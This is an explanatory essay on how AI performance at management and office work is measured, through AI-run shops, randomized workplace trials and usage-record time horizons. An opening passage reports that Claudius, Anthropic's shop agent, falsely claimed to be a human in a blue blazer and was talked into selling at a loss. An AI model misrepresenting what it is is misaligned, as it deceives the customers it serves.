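Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

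Anthropic's AI-run shop made a profit in its second phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic had switched to newer models, but it had also changed the tools and procedures. Nobody ran the old model with the new tools, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

One change was to add a second AI agent as Claudius's chief executive. Anthropic found that this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Claudius also continued to have legal problems, and was willing to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until someone pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

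Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, a later Andon Labs agent, had 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $5,000) in sales and lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. The sales figure leaves out costs, so it doesn't show whether the business was viable. The event could have been a mistake or a sensible investment, and an owner could not have told which from that month's accounts.

### Judgment without an answer key

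The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that require judgment about AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. A count of useful designs doesn't show how close the rest came to being useful, so it would be a poor way to track gradual improvement. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

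Choosing which evaluation to build resembles choosing which product to develop, although these tasks are not business decisions. A common explanation for the models' weakness is how they are trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as with a new research direction. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a stronger version of this argument, in which only time and real-world impact can reveal good research taste, so practice with artificial judges will never be enough. METR's results are consistent with that view but don't establish it, since a model could improve at judgment through other training.

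Business plans are easier to study because investors and competition judges already rate them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition and found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models' rankings of business models with experts' rankings. Sixty of the business models were generated by an AI and another 60 came from a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'.

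Averaging makes ratings more consistent because random errors cancel out. If two single ratings of the same plans have a correlation of 0.3, two averages of ten ratings each would have a correlation of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81. Averaging does not remove a bias that every rating shares, such as a preference for fashionable industries.

Both studies measure whether a model agrees with experts, not whether it correctly judges which firms will succeed. A model would score well if it shared the investors' mistakes, and would lose points for recognizing a good plan they had rejected. Researchers would have to follow the firms for years to find out which judgments were right, and the investors' money would have helped some of the firms succeed, which would complicate the comparison.

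### Forecasting as a substitute

Researchers can score forecasting more reliably than any other part of strategy. A plan to build a factory depends on predictions about demand, interest rates and competitors, and many such predictions prove right or wrong within months. One forecaster can also answer hundreds of questions, which reduces the kind of noise that makes firms' profits hard to compare.

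The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On *ForecastBench*, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier contests) scored 0.081 in October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101; lower scores are better. For a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate, that gap is roughly the difference between being 91% and 89% sure on a typical question. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

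Forecasting contests leave much of a strategist's job untested. Contest organizers write the questions, while a strategist has to notice which questions matter. Strategy also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how profits would change if the firm bought a competitor. Nobody can fully check such a forecast, because the firm either buys the competitor or doesn't, and its profits are known only for the option it chose. Forecasting contests avoid this problem but don't solve it.

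### What a management horizon could measure

A time horizon for management would need a substitute for the human working time used to measure software tasks. Researchers could use the length of a plan, the delay before feedback or the number of people a manager must coordinate.

Plan length is the easiest to record, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. A simulated day takes much less time than a day's work. If a person needed an hour for each of the 71 or so weekly rounds of decisions in *CEO-Bench*, the 500 days would take about nine working days. In *CEO Arena*, the rule-based program also survived 500 days in all 24 runs. Longer runs give agents more chances to go wrong, as the vending machine tests showed. But an agent that restocks a machine sensibly for a year has shown that it can act consistently, not that it can plan a year ahead.

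The delay before feedback is a better candidate because it matches the training explanation and mistakes do more harm when feedback is slow. But some decisions with distant results are easy. A treasurer needs little skill to choose a ten-year government bond, even though the final payment is a decade away. Judgment can also be hard without any delay. METR's researchers could assess the models' evaluation designs without waiting for real-world results, and the models still did badly.

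*CEO-Bench* varies many things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of delayed feedback. Researchers could test this by running the same simulated company several times and changing only how long customers take to cancel after quality drops. If models' results fell steadily relative to human players' as the delay grew, a model's feedback horizon could be clearly defined as the delay at which it does as well as a competent manager half the time.

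The number of people coordinated reflects a kind of difficulty that the other two measures don't. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) has a model divide resources among a company's activities while four simulated executives, each with private information, argue for their different priorities. The models tended to seek too much agreement, make bold moves that did not suit the situation and contradict their earlier decisions. The simulated executives are also language models, so the test may miss much of what makes real colleagues difficult, such as old grudges or fear of losing a job.

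Headcount probably matters less than how much people's interests conflict. Ten colleagues who want the same result can be easier to manage than two who want different results. Claudius lost money to individual customers who wanted cheap tungsten. A useful experiment would keep the number of executives at four and vary how much each gains by misleading the chief executive.

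## Experiments with people at work

An AI that fails most consulting tasks alone may still help a consultant, who can keep its good answers and ignore its bad ones. To find out, researchers have to give AI to workers and measure what changes. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is misleading, because keen users may have been faster to begin with. Random assignment solves this problem. If a company gives a tool to half its staff by lottery, the two halves should be alike in skill and enthusiasm, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

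Many workers who receive a tool never open it, so these trials usually produce one figure for the average effect on everyone who got access and another for the effect on those who used the tool. If access saves staff an average of six minutes a day and only a quarter of them use the tool, its users save an average of 24 minutes a day, assuming the others gain nothing.

### Customer support

In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. This design is weaker than random assignment because a firm might start with the teams most likely to improve anyway.

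*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT models. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and the best gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that customers' mood improved and fewer agents quit. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as consistent with the assistant spreading the habits of the best agents, and notes that average service quality did not change.

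If the number of cases stays the same, a 15% gain in cases per hour lets a firm cut its hours by 13%, not 15%. Staff who handled 1,150 cases in 1,150 hours would need 1,000 hours after the gain. If faster service attracts 5% more cases, they would need 1,050 hours, a cut of 8.7%. If it attracts 15% more, the firm saves no hours, and at 20% more it needs 50 extra.

Ni and colleagues ran a randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in January and February 2024. For four weeks, about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents could use an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. At the start of a chat it drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents used it in about a fifth of their chats.

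Access shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or less than six seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effects of using the assistant in every chat are about four times as large. On average, 38% of customers returned with the same problem within three days, and access did not change that share. The assistant did not alter Alibaba's rules on which solutions agents could offer.

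The gain was much smaller than 14% partly because the assistant worked only at the start of a chat. Agents took an average of 36 seconds to identify the problem in chats that lasted 466 seconds, so eliminating that stage would have shortened chats by less than 8%. Agents spent some of the remaining time getting approval from sellers or other departments.

Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the best fifth by 0.28. The best agents used it least. When they did use it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and answered more slowly, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

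The size of these differences is doubtful. If the fourth group's effect, which was not statistically significant, counts as zero, the five groups average 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect. This may be because some agents had more rated chats than others. Regression to the mean could also contribute, since agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to improve the next, with or without AI. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each group removes this problem only if the statistical model lets each group's ratings change separately over time.

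### An AI agent with human supervisors

Alibaba later tested an AI that answered customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 support workers over 17 days in August 2024. The company chose 302 of them at random to supervise the AI on standardized problems while handling all other chats themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were standardized enough for the AI.

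These chats were 16.8% shorter on average when a supervised AI handled them, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. Repeat contacts did not change significantly. The supervisors' other chats became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher, probably because the supervisors had more attention to give customers who needed it. Across all chats, the company saved 3.2% of chat time with no significant change in quality.

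The table divides the 11,069 chats that the AI started by how they ended, and compares them with similar chats that people handled throughout.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Change in duration | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
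| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

Customers served only by the AI did not return more often than others, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the AI communicates. When the software waited until a customer was upset before bringing in a supervisor, the supervisor wrote less and offered fewer solutions, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. This suggests that supervisors should step in early.

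This comparison is not randomized, however. The lottery determined who supervised the AI, but how each chat ended depended partly on the customer's behavior. Some of the upset customers would also have been upset if a person had handled the chat, and matching chats on the type of problem and the customer's history can't fully correct for that.

### Consulting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors, reports a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About a third of them worked without AI, a third used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts.

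About half of the consultants worked through up to 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 did such work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI scored the AI users' answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored lowest on an earlier task without AI gained the most, but higher scorers gained too.

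The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the course. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and graders found their reasoning more coherent and persuasive even when the recommendation was wrong.

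The researchers call the boundary between these kinds of work a jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. They built only one task beyond the frontier and adjusted it in advance until GPT-4 could not do it unaided. The trial therefore shows that AI can make experts worse at familiar work, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Product teams

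*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can replace a colleague. Between May and July 2024, employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist.

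The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people. Experts scored their proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with the average for people working alone without AI, quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 higher for individuals with AI, and 0.39 higher for pairs with AI. An improvement of 0.37 would put an average proposal ahead of about 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI.

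One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by only 0.15, which could be due to chance. Proposals written with AI ran to nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 for people working alone without it. The extra length may have impressed the experts.

Without AI, commercial staff favored commercial ideas and researchers favored technical ones, but with AI this difference nearly disappeared. Everyone produced five ideas and developed one, and AI did not help people choose the best of the five. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The AI groups still produced better proposals because their ideas were better on average.

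### Email, documents and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and meetings. The trial took place in the first year after Copilot's release, when the product ran on OpenAI's models. The later version of the paper covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms, and the researchers chose at random which workers got access.

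Access to Copilot reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Dillon and colleagues report that workers who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 suggests that about 36% of those with access were regular users. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on an earlier sample, found that nearly 40% were regular users and that users completed documents 12% faster.

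Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues conclude that Copilot mainly affected the parts of work that people could change on their own. For example, an employee can use an AI summary of a long email thread without asking anyone, but can't shorten a meeting alone. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The study's records of software use can't show whether people did anything valuable with the 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week.

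### Advice for small businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs over five months. They gave a randomly chosen group a business adviser powered by GPT-4 and left the rest without it, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

Otis and colleagues found that AI advice had no clear average effect on entrepreneurs' performance. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

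A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. With 320 firms in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.22 standard deviations, or about 18% of average profits if the standard deviation is 80% of the average. Effects on subgroups are even harder to measure, so the 15% and 8% estimates are rough.

### Job interviews by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied an AI that took over a whole stage of work, the job interview. A recruitment company in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed that it was an AI. Recruiters then reviewed every interview and the test scores and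 decided whom to hire.

The company made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on offers and retention. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the productivity of those hired did not fall.

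The AI covered more of the required topics, which may have given recruiters more to judge. Recruiters also reviewed only the human interviews they had conducted, so they may have judged the AI's interviews more generously than their own. But that generosity would not explain why more of the people hired after AI interviews stayed.

Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer. These applicants had lower test scores on average, so random assignment gives a more reliable comparison than letting applicants choose. About 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical problems in 7% of cases. Applicants found the AI less natural than a person, but fewer reported gender discrimination with it (3.3% versus 6.0%).

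Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, which offset some of the labor saved, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that the evidence comes from one provider, one labor market and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

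### Why skill matters differently from trial to trial

Weaker workers gained most in customer support and on the consultants' shoe tasks, but weaker entrepreneurs lost. One explanation is that some tasks require more judgment about the AI's output than others. A novice support agent who receives a good draft reply can send it, and it will resemble what an expert would have written without the AI. A struggling shopkeeper who receives five suggestions of mixed quality still has to recognize the good one, and may lack the skill to do so.

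Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that skill in using AI is partly separate from other kinds of ability. In their randomized experiment, people standing in for early-career office workers taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. AI raised the average result, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. People who were good at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers benefited, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. Giving participants concept maps narrowed the gap, so employers may be able to reduce it by standardizing how staff work with AI.

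### Gains at work and scores on tests

Alibaba's agent trial allows the most direct comparison with a benchmark. In August 2024, the AI finished 35% of its chats with real customers without human help, even though Alibaba had given it only standardized problems. Two months earlier, GPT-4o had completed 61% of the retail tasks with simulated customers in *τ-bench*.

Caution explains some of the difference, because the software and the supervisors took over chats that the AI might have finished. But some of the chats it finished did not solve the customer's problem. Across the trial, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. If that rate also held for the chats the AI finished, it finished only about 20% of its chats without a repeat contact in that time.

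Test scores are a poorer guide to how much AI helps as an assistant. GDPval estimated that trying GPT-4o first would slow a professional down. Yet the consultants were faster on the shoe tasks with the older GPT-4, and Copilot's users finished documents sooner. People in the trials could repair a flawed draft, which the estimate did not allow for. Support agents also ignored most of the assistant's suggestions. A low success rate does little harm when a worker can quickly see that an answer is bad, but much more when the error is hidden, as in the brand task.

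The trial and test results match most closely on work that depends on scattered facts. Consultants using AI missed the details in the interview notes, and the best agent passed only 22.7% of the consulting tasks on APEX-Agents, where agents have to search a project's files.

Voice agents completed at most 38% of the customer service calls in *τ-Voice* under realistic conditions, while the AI interviewer did its job well enough for recruiters to hire more people. These results seem to conflict, but the interviewer does not have to find a caller's account or change a record, and a person makes the hiring decision afterward. Mishearing a surname also has little effect on an interview, whereas it can ruin a support call.

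Language models evaluated written business strategies about as well as investors did, but advice from a language model did not clearly raise profits for business owners in Kenya. The models evaluating strategies only had to score them, while the Kenyan owners had to choose a suggestion, pay for it and make it work.

### Limits of the trials

Random assignment makes a comparison fair for the people in a trial and the tool they had at the time. Most of these trials were short. The one at Procter & Gamble lasted a day, and those at Alibaba lasted 17 days and four weeks. Alibaba's agents used the assistant more as the weeks passed, so a longer trial might have shown larger gains. It might also have shown workers losing skills they no longer practiced.

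The Procter & Gamble participants had enrolled in a program to learn about AI, so they were probably keener on it than their colleagues. According to *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), the firms that agree to run such experiments are mostly large and well resourced, so the experiments mostly leave out the smaller workplaces where most people work. Each employee can also test only one version of a tool at a time, so a firm with three plans for introducing AI usually tries one and waits months for the result.

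By the time a trial is published, the model it tested is out of date. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the consulting study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. The journal version came out almost three years after the version of GPT-4 used in the study. The paper on Alibaba's agent dates from May 2026 but describes an AI from 2024. Current models would probably finish more of the Alibaba chats and might solve the consulting study's brand task. These trials don't show whether people would check a better model's work less carefully.

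A comparison between colleagues can also miss effects that reach both groups. If Copilot's users sent longer emails, their colleagues without Copilot would have had more to read, and the trial would have overstated the time Copilot saved. In the Alibaba agent trial, researchers found one such side effect, on the supervisors' other chats, only because they looked for it.

Effects on the number of jobs are even harder to see in a trial. A firm that used AI to interview every applicant might hire 12% more people, or it might fill the same vacancies sooner and interview fewer applicants. We can't tell from the lottery which would happen, because it compares applicants' chances while the firm's need for workers stays the same.

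## Success rates in records of everyday AI use

AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do provide more recent evidence than workplace trials. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used these records to estimate how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths. Their results seem to be opposite. Claude's time horizon in everyday use was longer than METR's estimate for the same model, while OpenAI's agents did much worse on the company's own research than METR's tests would predict.

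### How a model reads the records

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) drew two million records from one week in November 2025. Half were conversations in Claude's chat product, and half came from Claude's programming interface (API), which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Claude read each anonymized transcript, matched the request to a task in the O*NET database, estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI, and judged whether the request had succeeded.

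Anthropic checked some of these ratings against a researcher's. It used a small set of chats that it had permission to read because their users had sent feedback. For the business records, it used internal and invented examples. Neither set represents ordinary use. Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one. Appel and colleagues call the ratings "directionally accurate", so a task that Claude rates as longer than another probably is longer, but Claude's estimate of the hours may be wrong.

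### Two horizons for one model

The average chat request would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and Claude succeeded 67% of the time. Through the API, the average was 1.7 hours and the success rate 49%. In chat, Claude succeeded more often on everyday personal matters (78%) than on software development (61%).

Appel and colleagues plotted success on each O*NET task against the time a human would need. In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. Success fell much more slowly in chat, where the line reached 50% only by extrapolation, at about 19 hours. METR's estimate of the 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of these records, was two hours.

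Small errors in the ratings would change these horizons a lot. If the typical task under an hour takes 30 minutes, the API figures imply a slope of about 0.18 per doubling of human time, which means success would fall by about 4.5 percentage points with each doubling. METR distrusts horizons when the slope is below 0.25. If Claude's ratings were five points too generous, the API horizon would drop from 3.5 hours to 1.6, and if they were five points too harsh, it would rise to 7.5.

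Each point on the plot is also an average for a whole O*NET task. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, covers bugs that take anywhere from five minutes to days to fix. An average of 3.5 hours can therefore include many requests that take much less time.

The lower success rate through the API doesn't show that businesses get worse results. API requests can't be linked to earlier ones, so each record covers a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If Claude made a mistake in one exchange and fixed it in the next, the records could include a failure and a success even though the business ended up with a finished job.

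### What users contribute

METR gives every model the same tasks, but Claude's users choose their own, and Anthropic notes that they favor tasks they are more confident will work. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the easier half of all four-hour tasks and 20% of the harder half. Its success rate would be 50% on a test that used all of them, but 65% in usage records if users brought three easier tasks for every harder one.

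Suppose a new model raises those rates to 90% and 50%. If its users then bring five hard tasks for every three easy ones, the overall success rate in the records will still be 65%, despite the model's large improvement. Appel and colleagues warn that, for this reason, better models may not improve their chart.

Users can also split up a long task and correct mistakes along the way. By METR's formula, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task in one attempt and a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task. If the user splits the four-hour task into four independent one-hour parts and accepts every result, the chance that all four succeed is only 17%. If the user notices every failure and has the model try that part once more, the chance rises to 58%. This gain depends on whether the user can recognize a bad result.

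People often intervene in this way even when using agents built to work alone. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successes on research tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If all those interventions were necessary, the agents would have succeeded less than half as often without them. If help raised a model's success rate from 25% to 50% at every task length near its horizon, then at a slope of 0.6, help would make the horizon about 3.6 times as long.

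### Experienced users and later editions

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the next edition of the index, used chats from February 2026 to compare new users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. The experienced users succeeded about five percentage points more often. They also brought different tasks, but the gap was still about three points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four after further adjustments for the model, the purpose and the user's country. Success through the API fell by a similar amount each time task length doubled, so the same model could have a much longer horizon for an experienced user.

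Practice is a plausible explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that experienced users were 8.7 points less likely to give Claude an instruction without any further back-and-forth. But early adopters may already have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week to separate learning from these effects.

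The latest edition, from June 2026, focuses on what people produce with Claude and on a survey of users. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more people now have agents work for long stretches. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one human prompt. If users' corrections explain much of the 19-hour horizon in chat, the same model should have a shorter horizon when users give it only one prompt.

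### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's researchers are unusually well placed to judge their agents' work. OpenAI measures success by having an AI agent look for the actual outcome of each task, and it excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This standard is probably stricter than having Claude judge success from a transcript, because code that looks right in a conversation may fail when someone runs it.

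OpenAI reported that success rates on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, while those on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of task length in March and by 0.46 in October, on either side of METR's average of 0.6 for software.

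A line through the two rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that pace the horizon doubles every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate.

| | METR's tests | Claude through the API | Claude in chat | OpenAI's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 |
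| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Businesses | Users | Researchers |
| Human help | None | Not visible in a single exchange | Yes | None counted |
| Who judges success | Mostly a scoring program | Claude | Claude | An AI agent that looks for the outcome |
| 50% horizon | 2 hours | 3.5 hours | 19 hours (extrapolated) | 2.2 hours (calculated above) |

Success also depended on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories may overlap.

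| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The agents did best at watching, answering and explaining, and worst at building complicated systems. The 69% success rate for communication doesn't apply to office communication generally, since explaining an experiment to a colleague at an AI company is quite different from calming an angry customer.

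These differences also make the overall success rate depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in this mix may explain part of the rise since March. If half of the agents' tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing code to serve models, their average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the average would be 63% even if the agents had not improved.

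Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, but they also use it every day.

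### Are real horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart. Benchmark-based estimates of that length are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

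Those longer estimates are themselves extrapolated from a general capability score compiled by Epoch AI, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though 15 is probably too low because it compares agents from October with a model from early 2026.

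Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such requests shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. That means odds of eight to one instead of four to one, which at OpenAI's October slope shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly three. The same share of impossible requests shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

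Whether to make this adjustment depends on the purpose of the comparison. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so the adjustment makes a comparison of ability fairer. But unclear requests are part of real work. Lee points out that workplace goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree afterward on whether it went well. An employer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should leave the ambiguous requests in.

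The choice of whose time to measure probably explains more of the gap. Naam acknowledges an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's low-context workers, and in METR's small experiment with its own code maintainers, the ratio was five to 18. If OpenAI's times assume someone who knows the project, dividing the 33-fold gap by METR's ratios leaves a 1.8- to 6.6-fold gap. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so this correction may be too large.

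Researchers' choice of tasks could also lower the measured rate. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once at busy times. When a failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time, it makes sense to give agents tasks that will probably fail. Claude's users have reason to avoid such tasks if they must follow each conversation from start to finish.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied, and this claim is better supported. Extending the lines through OpenAI's published rates gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Both 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data, but they suggest that the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable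 on short ones. In METR's original tests, the two horizons had grown at nearly the same pace.

Naam is right that employers shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task they can give an agent without checking its work. But the 33-fold gap is weak evidence that agents are 33 times less capable than benchmarks suggest, because much of the gap may come from comparing experts' hours with newcomers' hours.

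### Work that never reaches AI

Usage records contain only the tasks people chose to give to AI. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data or act in other programs. Tools for software development made up 67% of these and 90% of downloads. Success rates for agents therefore mostly describe programmers' work, even when the records come from a general-purpose product.

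In Anthropic's June survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions were for management tasks. Managers probably used Claude mostly for other things, such as writing or analysis. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than newcomers did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. A high success rate on the management tasks in the records would be weak evidence of how well AI could do the ones managers keep for themselves.

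A similar gap appears in science. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists surveyed said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning also made up a minimal share of what agents at the company wrote.

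### After the session ends

A transcript usually stops before anyone uses the result. Claude may mark a contract summary as a success when the user leaves without complaining, even if a lawyer finds a missing clause a week later. Alibaba could count customers who came back with the same problem, but a company that supplies AI to other firms has no such record.

Some errors may stay hidden for a long time because nobody reads the work closely. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. OpenAI reduces this problem by looking for actual outcomes, but according to TechRadar, it also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

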